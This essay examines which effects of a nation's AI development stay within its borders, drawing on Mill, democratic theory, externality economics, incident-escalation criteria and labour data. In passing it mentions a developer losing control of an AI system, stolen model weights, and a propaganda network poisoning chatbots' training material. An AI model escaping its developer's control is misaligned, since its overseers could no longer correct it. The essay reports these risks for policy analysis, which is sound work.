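# Which Effects of a Nation's AI Development Stay Within Its Borders

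## What is being sorted, and why borders matter

Governments, companies and laboratories in many countries build or use artificial intelligence (AI), each under its own country's rules. AI development, in the wide sense, includes research, training, internal use, sale and release. Many of its effects stay within the country, but some reach people in other countries, who had no vote on the rules and may never have heard of the project. The distinction matters for the old political question of how far a nation may decide things for itself.

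Two cases from 2026 lie near opposite ends of the range. The Canada Revenue Agency runs a chatbot on its website that held over 445,000 sessions and received more than 657,000 questions between late February and the end of April (*Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA*, 2026). The chatbot draws on the text of the government's website. It can tell a user when a return is due but cannot look into anyone's account (*CRA's online chat services*). If it gets a deadline wrong, a Canadian taxpayer files late. A few people abroad owe Canadian tax and may consult it too, but its effects reach little further.

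The other case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot launched in its own apps on 23 October 2026. By 5 November, Moonshot had posted the model's weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and Kimi has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Kimi is an open-weight model because anyone can download its weights and use them to run or modify it.

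Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data so that the model would not advance what freely available models can do. The effect was fairly small. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot chose that level of ability for everyone in the world who runs flawed software, and they all have some stake in it.

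Both decisions were national, in that an institution acted inside its own country and under that country's law, but only the Canadian one looks purely domestic.

### The claim that outsiders have no say

The claim at issue is that outsiders have no say over how a country builds and uses AI, because peoples have a right to govern themselves and those choices are part of self-government.

Both of the United Nations human rights covenants of 1966 support the first premise, since they open with the right of all peoples to self-determination. Governments have recently come close to the conclusion too. In July 2026 the Chinese delegation submitted a position paper to a UN meeting on digital security, asserting that countries have the right to choose their own paths of AI development (Tao and Sun, *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, 2026). Two months later President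 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The American position is narrower than the claim, since a government can refuse international control and still admit that its neighbours have grounds for complaint. China's paper limits its own position by also calling on states not to damage each other's critical infrastructure by cyber means.

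The day after Trump spoke, the Security Council heard the opposite view from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. He said that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He was concerned about catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of human control over AI systems. At the same meeting, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

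The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of AI. Nobody at the Security Council was worried about tax chatbots, and a right to choose one's own path of AI development sounds much stronger for a tax chatbot than for a tool that breaks into foreign hospitals' computers. "AI" covers too wide a range of systems for all of it to be either a national matter or an international one.

### Why it matters where the effects fall

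The claim depends on geography because self-government is a people's authority over its own affairs. If country A adopts a policy whose effects fall mostly on country B, the people of B live under a decision they had no part in, which self-government is supposed to rule out. A cannot invoke self-government against B's interference while its own policy interferes with B in the same way. B has the same right as A, so the right protects A's choices only as far as they concern A.

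A nation's choice is self-regarding when its direct effects fall on that nation alone, or on others only with their free consent. Effects that reach outsiders only through prices, wages or demand do not count as direct. John Stuart Mill made a similar distinction about individual liberty, and applying it to whole countries requires some care about which effects count.

The clause about consent is important. The British government also has a chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which runs on the same language model as the American company Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, according to the government's page *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). American decisions about training therefore have a direct effect across a border, because they shape what British citizens read about British public services. But the British government chose the supplier and can drop it, so it has consented to this much of the effect.

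But agreeing to buy a service does not mean agreeing to everything the seller's country may do afterwards. In June 2026 the US administration moved, on national security grounds, to block people living outside the United States from Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic suspended access to them worldwide. Foreign customers abruptly lost a service they had bought, without their consent. Tao and Sun, writing in a Chinese state newspaper but citing Reuters, add that European lawmakers renewed their calls for digital independence.

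Defenders of the claim can reply that even where effects cross a border, no world government exists to overrule the country that caused them, and giving outsiders a say could give rivals a veto. That is a fair worry about remedies, but it doesn't make the choice self-regarding. When a choice affects people in other countries, "this is our own business" no longer settles the matter, and the country has to offer some other defence, for instance that the harm is slight or that the benefits outweigh it. It doesn't follow that outsiders may dictate the choice, or even that they have the better case.

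### Five stages in the life of a model

Effects cross borders at different stages of a project. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose model by engineering task, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. Dividing the work by who has access to the model is more useful for studying borders, and gives five stages: research and training, internal use, sale at home, sale abroad, and open release. An example is Heron, an imagined model that a private company trains in a country that could be almost anywhere.

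Heron starts in research and training. The company gathers text from across the internet, much of it by foreign writers, and tens of thousands of specialised chips process it for weeks or months. Staff then refine the raw model with chosen examples and feedback. The whole effort costs hundreds of millions of dollars, judging by Bengio and colleagues' figures for leading systems. Nobody outside the company has used Heron yet, but its data centre has been drawing electricity throughout, and competitors abroad may well have heard that something is coming.

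Internal use comes next. The company's own programmers use Heron to work on their code, and perhaps to help design its successor. A developer can keep a model at this stage permanently. Outsiders see very little of it, and Bengio and colleagues point to internally used systems as an area where public knowledge is especially limited. A foreign government worried about this stage mostly has to guess what is happening, and often the home government does too.

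Then the company sells Heron at home. "Sale" should include free services, such as Canada's tax chatbot. Customers reach Heron through a website or connect their own software to it, while the weights stay on the company's machines. The company can watch for misuse, refuse a request or close an account, but it cannot stop customers from keeping the answers. Those answers can be used for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation works even when the stronger model's weights are secret. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) raises the suspicion that Kimi K3 owed some of its ability to this technique.

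Selling abroad changes who the customers are but, technically, little else. A foreign bank or ministry opens an account, and the company can still close it, as Anthropic's foreign customers found out in June. The buyer has consented, but the people it uses Heron on may not have. When a ministry buys a system for screening visa applicants, its consent hardly covers the applicants.

With open release, the company posts Heron's weights for anyone to download. It can no longer cut off a user by closing an account, and it cannot recall the copies. Users can run the model on their own machines, where nobody monitors them, and can remove its safeguards more easily.

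Models do not always follow this order. Moonshot went from selling Kimi K3.1 Pro to giving away its weights in under two weeks. A thief can also move a model to a later stage by copying its weights while it is still in internal use.

### Contained, containable and uncontained effects

The other thing to sort is how firmly an effect stays put. Examples from outside AI show the differences most easily.

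A contained effect stays almost wholly inside the country, even without special measures to keep it there. Most effects of a school curriculum are contained. If a ministry drops geometry, the country's own pupils don't learn it, and its universities and employers take in students and workers who don't know it. The definition includes "almost" because some of those pupils will emigrate.

A containable effect crosses the border only after a further step that the country could prevent, such as export or release. For example, an artillery piece in a domestic depot has no effect on a civil war on another continent. It normally needs an export licence to leave the country, and a minister can refuse to sign one, so any harm it does in that war is harm the country could have contained.

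An uncontained effect crosses the border whatever the country realistically does, short of giving up the activity. For example, carbon dioxide from a coal plant mixes into the shared atmosphere. Border controls can't stop it, and it spreads whether the plant's electricity is exported or used at home.

These labels apply to individual effects rather than whole projects, because one project can have effects of all three kinds. Heron might put some local translators out of work, help a foreign criminal write malicious code once the weights are public, and add to global emissions from the first week of training.

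The labels can also change during a project. Any harm strangers might do with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro was containable only until Moonshot posted the weights on 5 November, because until then it could have kept them private. What can "realistically" be contained also depends on security, since a poorly secured laboratory may be unable to keep in what a better secured one could.

AI harms cross borders in varied ways. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) gave an early list that included models anyone can reach online, copies made against the developer's wishes, AI-designed pathogens released far from where they were designed, propaganda and targeted phishing, and competition that pushes firms and states into greater risks. They concluded that regulation country by country would probably be inadequate in some places and disjointed in others.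 Their subject was frontier AI, which they define as models capable enough to threaten public safety. An older model that meets this definition still counts as frontier AI after newer ones have overtaken it.

Yet the items on the list do not all count against a nation's claim in the same way. A developer grants online access and a government can forbid it, but competitive pressure may begin as soon as rivals learn of a project, before there is anything to grant or forbid. This difference also matters for Bengio's statement to the Security Council. If an effect is uncontained, a country's claim to decide alone is open to challenge from the moment the activity starts. If the effect is only containable, the country can still say that everything up to the decisive step was its own affair, so the dispute with its neighbours is about that step.

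### Benefits cross as well

Benefits cross borders as well as harms. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. Mozilla advocates for open models and picked its examples accordingly, but the advantage is real, because a farmer with a copy on the phone does not depend on a distant company's servers or on a distant government's permission to use them. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model came within three points of the best closed model, at 60% of the price.

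Benefits and harms often cross borders by the same route. A government that forbids open release to keep a hacking tool at home also withholds a cheap programming assistant from people abroad who would have welcomed it. Some of them will call that itself a harm, as Anthropic's foreign customters might. A country also can't treat the benefits it sends abroad as cancelling out the harms, because the people who gain are often not the people who lose. For example, healthier cassava helps the farmer but does nothing for a hospital whose records a criminal has locked.

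## Which effects abroad count against a nation's claim to decide alone

Almost any use of AI has some effect abroad, so a nation's claim to decide alone depends on which of those effects count. John Stuart Mill made the best-known attempt to draw a line of this kind, for individuals, in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, so others may reason or plead with a man who is ruining his own life, but they may not force him to stop.

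Mill's protected sphere covers conduct that affects only the person who chooses it, or affects others only with their free and undeceived consent. He used "only" to mean "directly, and in the first instance", because whatever affects one person can affect others through that person.

Mill himself raised an objection to that qualification, which is that no one lives in isolation. A man who wastes his fortune injures the relatives who lived on it. If he wrecks his health, he may become a burden on his neighbours, and his example may corrupt people who see it. If all of this counts as harm to others, no conduct is left in the protected sphere.

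Mill accepted these facts but denied that they all count. A spendthrift who cannot pay his debts deserves blame for failing his creditors, and would deserve it just as much if he had put their money into the most prudent investment. Similarly, a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. Each has broken a "distinct and assignable obligation" to somebody. An act also loses its protection if it causes definite damage to others, or a definite risk of it. When people merely live less well than they might, society suffers a vaguer loss, which Mill thought it could bear for the sake of freedom.

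### From a person to a nation

Some of this applies well to countries. Suppose a country spends its whole education budget on a useless AI tutor. Its people end up poorer and less skilled, and its trading partners sell it a little less. The partners' loss is like the vague loss Mill told society to put up with. But suppose the same country had promised by treaty to run a flood-warning service for everyone on a shared river, and then replaced its forecasters with an unreliable model. It would have a definite obligation to the people downstream, and they would face a definite risk of drowning.

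An individual who makes a bad choice for himself bears the result, which is why others should leave him alone. The same reasoning does not extend to a nation, because its policy may harm people who voted against it or had no vote. Mill wrote that what people call "self-government" is really the rule of each person by everyone else.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was a grave wrong even though nearly all the harm stayed inside the Netherlands. The tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm to help select claims for checks, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large sums back from them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A contained effect can therefore be impermissible, but the people with a complaint are the country's own residents, and foreigners can't object on the ground that the policy harmed them.

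Mill came closest to treating a whole community like a person when he discussed the Mormons of Utah. He disliked their polygamy, and their critics wanted to suppress it by force, but he thought outsiders should leave the Mormons alone as long as they committed no aggression against other nations and let dissatisfied members leave. He added that the people who suffered under the bad law had not asked outsiders for help. A government that uses AI to stop its critics from leaving the country fails the second condition even if no foreigner is affected.

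Two other features of the essay apply poorly to nations. Mill denied liberty to what he called "backward states of society" and accepted despotism over them for their own improvement. Anyone who defends national self-government today has to drop that exception, since the right in the UN covenants belongs to all peoples. Mill's advice to tolerate vague losses is also easier to accept when one person causes them than when a large country does, because the country's diffuse effects can be very big. The essay offers useful distinctions but leaves open where to draw the line for nations, and there are at least five candidates.

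### Any effect abroad

The broadest standard would count every effect on anyone outside the country. The best argument for it is the all-affected principle in democratic theory, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle explains why a colony has a grievance against a distant parliament even when that parliament governs it competently.

Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) argues that a people cannot decide by vote who belongs to the electorate, because it would need an electorate to hold that vote. The all-affected principle would instead include everyone the decision affects, but who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who they are. In a referendum on releasing the weights of Heron, the imagined model, misuse of the weights would harm people abroad only if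 the vote favoured release, so nobody could know beforehand whether to include those people. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. That gives nearly everybody on Earth a vote on nearly everything, unless each people accepts narrower limits on what it may decide.

Some critics reject the principle itself. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Others have tried to repair the principle. David Owen (2012) defended the narrower reading, under which only people actually affected count, against Goodin's charge that it is incoherent. Sarah Song (2012) argued that the state should still set the bounds of the electorate, partly because states secure the rights and solidarity that political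 equality needs.

Even if a nation's claim to decide alone fails, foreigners may not be entitled to a vote. They might instead be owed a warning, compensation, or just a reason for the decision. So the all-affected principle could be too strong as a rule about voting but still correctly imply that outsiders have some kind of claim.

Even in that weaker form, "any effect" is too wide. Suppose people abroad are dismayed to learn that a country's churches let AI write their sermons. Their dismay is real, but Mill held that a person's offence at someone else's opinion is not on a par with the believer's own feeling for it. The problem is also unusually severe for AI. UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025) points out that people can copy and deploy AI virtually anywhere, so its influence extends past borders. If all of that influence counted, no country could claim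 to decide any AI policy alone.

### Only significant harm

The obvious correction is to count only significant harm. Countries cannot avoid causing one another some small harms, and a rule against all of them would mainly produce disputes. The legal duty not to cause cross-border harm is likewise limited to significant harm.

Small harms add up. If an AI scam takes one cent from each of a billion people, nobody loses enough to notice, but together the victims lose ten million dollars. A harm threshold applied to each victim or each incident would miss it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) identifies this weakness in the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Both laws assess incidents one at a time, so they can miss manipulation and psychological harm that appear only across many incidents.

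Gomez and colleagues' clearest example is the Pravda network, a Russian state-sponsored operation that publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. One more article hardly matters, but together they have affected the material that AI models learn from and look up. The researchers cite a 2025 audit in which major chatbots repeated the network's stories as fact. They propose grouping incidents that share a cause and judging the total. It seems right to treat nations the same way and apply the threshold to the combined effects of a country's policy, though this makes it harder to predict which policies will cross it.

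### Direct effects but not price effects

Economists draw a distinction that would exclude many effects abroad from counting against a nation's claim to decide alone. A price effect, or pecuniary externality, reaches outsiders only by changing prices, wages or demand. A direct effect, or technological externality, reaches them some other way, as smoke from a factory reaches the laundry next door. Jacob Viner's *Cost Curves and Supply Curves* (1931) separated effects that firms have on one another through prices from effects that change what a firm can physically produce. Tibor Scitovsky's *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954) developed the distinction.

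The case for leaving out price effects is that every loss has a matching gain. Suppose a foreign translation agency handles 1,000 documents a year at $100 each, and competition from Heron forces its price down to $60. The agency loses $40,000 a year in revenue, which its customers save. When a criminal uses Heron to lock a hospital's records, patients miss treatment, and nobody receives a matching gain. Even if the hospital pays the criminal a ransom, that doesn't make up for the patients' missed treatment.

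Mill reached a similar view without relying on economics. He argued that whoever wins a competitive examination benefits from the losers' disappointment, but the losers have no right to be spared it. They can complain only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. If nations could object to price effects, foreign governments would have a say in every good harvest and every improved school system.

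Still, the gain that matches a loss may go to people in another country. An island might live by transcribing medical notes for foreign clinics until cheap AI takes over the work. The clinics then gain what the islanders lose, and no government taxes the clinics to help the island. Price changes can also leave people worse off overall instead of just moving money around. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that this can happen where information is imperfect or some markets are missing, which is nearly everywhere. Scitovsky had already acknowledged that price effects matter for countries trying to industrialise, because today's prices are a poor guide to which investments will pay off together.

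Price effects can be serious, and there may be good reasons of fairness to help the people they hurt. Mill gives the better reason for not counting them against a nation's claim to decide alone, which is that outsiders have no right to a country's continued business or to protection from its competition, so losing that business is not interference in their affairs.

### Only effects that outsiders cannot decline

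Another argument depends on whether outsiders have a choice. A country that only offers a product leaves its neighbours free to refuse it, so it seems odd for them to complain about something they chose to buy.

The option to refuse a foreign AI product protects potential buyers better than it protects third parties. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, discusses an Australian mayor who considered suing the American company OpenAI because its chatbot, ChatGPT, had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead. Even if he had never used ChatGPT, it could still have defamed him when other people asked about him. The Australian government might have blocked the service, but that would have denied it to every Australian who wanted it.

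An effect should count as one that outsiders can decline only if they can avoid it without giving up something they were entitled to keep. Otherwise, a hospital could decline an AI-assisted attack by hiring more security staff or going back to paper, just as a householder could decline a burglary by building a higher wall. With this qualification, the distinction between effects outsiders can decline and those they cannot has much in common with Mill's requirement of free and undeceived consent. It also explains why a cyberattack and a sales offer are so different even when both come from the same model.

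### Risks as well as realised harms

The last candidate is the risk of any of the earlier harms, whether or not the harm ever happens. Mill rightly counted a "definite risk of damage" alongside damage itself. A country that stores explosives against its neighbour's border wall already affects the neighbour by putting it in danger.

The argument is strongest where the harm would be permanent. Gomez and colleagues borrow a result from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that an irreversible act under uncertainty has an added disadvantage because it removes the option of acting differently once more is known. A developer who discovers that someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model cannot see what the thief does next, so by the time anyone confirms a harm, it may be too late to prevent further harm.

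But nearly everything raises some risk. Even teaching chemistry slightly raises the chance of a poisoning. Mill warned that governments can abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom can be described as making some crime easier. His example was the sale of poisons. If people used poisons only for murder, a ban on making them would be right, but poisons also have useful purposes, and a ban would hurt everyone who buys them for those. He preferred warning labels and a record of sales. Frontier models pose much the same problem, except that they can be copied.

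Evidence on AI risks also comes slowly. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. In a dispute between nations, a rival could invoke an imaginary danger to hold back a competitor, and a developer could use the lack of proof to dismiss a real one.

For a harm to count as "definite," someone should at least be able to describe how it would happen and whom it would affect. Its probability can be small if the harm is large enough. A one in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, for example, means a hundred expected deaths. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) proposed that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable when it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Countries let foreign airliners fly over their cities on roughly these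 terms. It is much less clear that frontier AI development meets this condition for people who have never used a frontier model.

### What is left to self-government

None of the five lines is adequate alone, but they can be combined. An effect abroad counts against a nation's claim when it is direct, outsiders cannot reasonably decline it, and, added together with similar cases, it amounts to significant harm or a definite risk of it.

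The combined line leaves a good deal to self-government. Defenders of national choice may object that in a connected world every effect crosses a border somewhere, so a rule of this kind leaves a country nothing to decide alone, but that would be true of the widest line. Under the combined line, a country can decide whether its courts accept machine translation, whether its schools use AI tutors, how its tax office answers questions, and which public jobs to keep for people. These choices have faint effects abroad, mostly through prices or foreigners' opinions, but those effects don't give outsiders grounds for complaint. The country is entitled to make such choices itself, even if it makes them badly.

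A nation also keeps part of its claim to decide alone when an effect abroad does count against it. Outsiders can object to the release of Heron's weights, but that doesn't give them a say over the company's working hours, its taxes or the language Heron uses.

The reply is stronger for the most capable systems. If a model is so dangerous that even storing it exposes other countries to a definite risk, then few decisions about it belong to one nation alone. But that is because of the danger, and the same would be true of a laboratory that kept smallpox. It is less certain whether a rival's reaction counts as an effect of a country's own development, because the rival chooses how to react.

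### Measuring how much falls abroad

Saying that an effect counts does not say how much of it other people bear. A simple ratio does:

external share = harm abroad ÷ (harm at home + harm abroad)

If Heron's release causes $60 million of harm at home and $40 million abroad, the external share is 40%. Like the label "contained", the share applies to each effect separately, not to a whole project. For a risk, the share is based on expected harm instead of actual harm. If a harm fell evenly on everyone in the world, the external share would equal the fraction of the world's population living outside the country.

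The ratio is most useful for predicting how a government will behave. Suppose the release also brings $30 million of benefits, all at home. A government that considers only its own residents forbids the release, because it would do $60 million of harm at home. Now suppose the government first spends money on protecting its own hospitals and banks, and harm at home falls to $10 million. It then allows the release, because the benefits exceed the harm to its own residents. Total harm, at $50 million, is still well above the benefits, and the external share has risen from 40% to 80%.

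The share of harm that falls abroad does not measure how much foreigners lose. In the example, they lose $40 million in both cases, so the higher share does not leave them worse off. Their complaint depends on the amount, and a small share of an enormous harm can matter far more than all of a trivial one. The share is also hard to calculate, because nobody has a good way to measure a defamed mayor and a hospital locked out of its computers on one scale, and for many AI harms the figures would be guesses. Rough estimates are often enough, though. The share is clearly close to zero for the Dutch benefits scandal and close to one for a cyberattack aimed only at foreigners.

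### Areas of policy that look domestic

Nobody seems to have calculated external shares across AI policy, but there is a related exercise. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, asked which parts of AI governance countries should handle together. They started from the view that cooperation is complex and costly, and that not every issue needs it. They then assessed nine policy areas on four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

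- cross-border externalities, meaning effects on other countries
- regulatory arbitrage, where companies move to wherever the rules are weakest
- uneven governance capacity, because some states lack the staff or expertise to regulate
- interoperability, the need for different countries' systems and rules to work together

International governance showed strong benefits in five areas: oversight of companies that rent out computing power, content provenance (ways of showing where an image or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and protocols for managing risk. The benefits were lower or mixed in four others: data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the organisations involved, concludes that countries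 should govern those four areas nationally or with less internationalisation.

A country has a fairly clear claim to decide alone on privacy and bias. It can protect its residents' privacy by regulating whoever handles their data, without any foreign government's permission. Bias depends heavily on local conditions, since the groups at risk of unfair treatment differ between Brazil and Japan, and people in each country are likely to know more about their own case.

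Even bias can cross borders. UNCTAD warns that systems trained on skewed data are likely to ignore particular social and cultural contexts. A biased hiring tool used only in the country that built it will mistreat that country's applicants, but if it is sold abroad, it will also mistreat people whom the designers never considered. The country can contain this effect by not exporting the tool.

Chip distribution is more unusual than the rest of the group, because a country that refuses to sell advanced chips does so to affect somebody abroad. A low or mixed result therefore cannot mean that the effects are domestic. A more likely explanation is that buyers and sellers of chips want opposite things, so they have little to gain from common rules.

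Using Dennis and colleagues' results to support a nation's claim to decide alone requires caution, because only the first of their factors is about effects on outsiders. Interoperability can justify an international standard for something harmless, such as the size of shipping containers, and a serious harm can be a poor subject for a treaty if the country causing it refuses to sign. The judgment that something is "better governed nationally" is advice about institutions and doesn't establish that foreigners have no complaint.

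Tran, by contrast, argues that cross-border harms are "structurally inherent" to AI supply chains. One firm trains a model, another in a different country adapts it, and a third may sell the result somewhere else. In Tran's example, a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The company's liability is relatively clear, but it remains unsettled whether the American developer owes the patients anything.

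AI supply chains are international, and Tran is probably right that they will produce more disputes. But Tran defines cross-border harm broadly, to include any harm whose impacts, scale or causal chains extend beyond one state. In the chatbot case, the causal chain crosses a border, but the people injured are in the deploying company's own country. For that country, the harm is domestic, and a decision to allow the chatbot would still be its own. For the United States, the same injury is an effect abroad, though it required a foreign company to choose the model and offer it to patients. So even if crossing borders is "inherent" to the supply chain, that may tell us little about how much of any particular effect falls abroad.

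Tran is more persuasive on what should happen after harm occurs. National courts struggle with cases where the victim, the deployer and the developer live under different laws, so Tran looks for models in the schemes that compensate people for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. Some of these pay victims without proof of fault, or draw on a common fund. Tran doubts that states in an AI arms race will agree on anything similar, but such a fund would in principle be one way to honour outsiders' claims without giving them the worldwide vote that Goodin's argument led to.

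### When an incident needs an international response

A government facing an accident has little time to debate which effects abroad count. Gomez and colleagues offer a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding whether to escalate an AI incident, which means asking other countries to help contain or respond to it. They tried it on ten documented incidents and on variants of them.

The first step in the chart is to check whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the rules cover that type of system. The chart applies to all fields, including military ones. Three events trigger escalation immediately, even if no one has confirmed harm: an AI system helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a system. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*,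 explain that in these cases there is little time to intervene and no single organisation can see the whole path from the event to the harm. Escalating in these cases amounts to accepting the argument for counting risks, but only for a few of them.

If none of the three has occurred, the chart's user checks whether the incident belongs to a wider pattern and how severe the harm is on a five-level scale. Harm at the top two levels, "severe" and "catastrophic", leads to escalation. Below that, the user still escalates the incident to other countries if they must work together to stop it spreading, or if it has done irreversible damage with consequences abroad. A near miss that reveals a fault likely to exist elsewhere leads to an alert.

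Because the question about spread comes after the one about severity, severe harm leads to escalation even if all of it falls inside one country. That makes sense for an emergency procedure, since a country in serious trouble may need foreign help and others may need a warning. But harm can need an international response without counting against a nation's claim to decide alone. A country struck by an earthquake, for example, may need international help, but it hasn't wronged its neighbours.

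The criterion about irreversible damage bears more directly on who has a claim. Gomez and colleagues measure irreversibility from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). They apply this scale to whether anyone can halt the harmful process, whether the operator can regain control, whether the technical system can be restored, and whether society can recover. An incident can be easy to reverse at one of these four levels and hard to reverse at another. Engineers might quickly block a source of poisoned training data, for example, but still have to retrain the model from the beginning. Because the early facts are usually unclear, the framework uses the worst plausible figure until better evidence arrives.

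Irreversible damage in one country leads to escalation when it affects others through "interconnection, dependency, or precedent". Interconnection and dependency are definite routes by which harm could spread. Precedent is more doubtful. It resembles the bad example that Mill's critics complained of, and he answered that someone who sees another person come to harm is more likely to be warned than tempted. A country that ruins its own public services with AI may well warn its neighbours against doing the same. They could reasonably want to hear about the damage, but they would have a much weaker case for claiming that it had injured them.

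A country may also be wrong about where an incident's effects have gone. Gomez and colleagues found that the Pravda operation left no signal in any AI developer's own systems, and that only intelligence services, journalists and media auditors detected it. Similarly, no company can see patterns across several companies' models on its own. A government that relies on its own developers' reports could sincerely describe a harm as domestic when most of it fell on people abroad.

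## Jobs and wages

Jobs are the usual example of a domestic effect of AI. When a Canadian insurer replaces its claims clerks with software, the people who lose their wages live in Canada, and Canadian employment insurance supports them while they look for other work. Canadian taxpayers fund any retraining. Voters who think the change came too fast can say so at the next election, and Parliament can respond with different taxes, benefits or rules on dismissal.

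This assumes the clerks are Canadian. If the insurer had been paying an office in Manila to process its claims, the same software would put people out of work who can't vote in Canada or collect Canadian benefits. How much of the effect stays in the country depends on where firms had the work done before they automated it.

### Young workers in an adopting country

Some of the best evidence from inside an adopting country comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks.

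Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

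The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Base pay followed similar trends in jobs more and less exposed to AI, although the records leave out bonuses and stock. The person typically harmed is therefore a graduate who never got an offer and may not know that AI contributed.

AI may have had little to do with the declines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as descriptive, not as proof of cause. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. The gap was also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, at about 2 points between 2022 and 2024 compared with 13 in the payroll data. However,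 the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after a pandemic boom should have worn off. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that researchers are divided, with some doubting that AI caused the declines and few finding any effect on overall employment.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, come closer to showing cause and effect. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that could buy Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft-owned GitHub. (Dillon works for Microsoft's research arm.) Early buyers were already hiring faster, so comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't would mislead. But large firms find it easiest to adopt new software when an existing contract with the supplier comes up for review, and GitHub's customers had fixed their review dates before Copilot existed, so the timing of a firm's review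 had little to do with its hiring plans.

A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than one still waiting for a review, and it was hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers. If the review affected hiring only by prompting some firms to adopt Copilot, those firms must account for the whole difference. Their technical hiring would then have fallen by 29%, from about 55 hires a quarter to about 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by around 40%, while departures did not rise. The same firms went on hiring accountants as before, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation.

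So at least one AI tool reduced hiring, mainly of beginners who would have spent much of their time writing code. The effect on the whole economy could be smaller, since people these firms don't hire may find work elsewhere, or larger, if the firms take business from competitors. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly suggested code for a person to accept. Agents that carry out whole programming tasks could replace more people, including more senior ones.

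The firms are multinationals, and 83% of them had staff in India before Copilot was released, so the effects may not be limited to American graduates.

### How a job loss crosses the border

A nation's AI most directly affects jobs abroad when companies at home use it and buy less from foreign suppliers. Suppose an American phone company pays a contractor in the Philippine city of Cebu to answer questions about bills. The company then subscribes to Heron, the imagined model, in the United States and uses it to handle the simple calls. When the contract comes up for renewal, the company asks for 200 agents instead of 500. The contractor lays off 300 people, who then spend less in Cebu's shops. This happens although nobody in Cebu has used Heron, and its developer may not sell it there.

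This route matters a great deal to the Philippines because about 75% of its outsourcing industry's clients are in the United States, according to a World Bank report covered by Manila Bulletin (2025).

It is unclear whether firms that automate will cut more jobs abroad or at home, and Raymond and Dillon give reasons for both. A coding assistant can help an engineer in Bangalore understand unfamiliar code without waiting for a colleague in Chicago to wake up, which strengthens the case for employing the cheaper engineer. But firms tend to send abroad the tasks they can specify precisely, and those may be the easiest to automate. Firms may also find it less embarrassing to cut jobs far from their headquarters.

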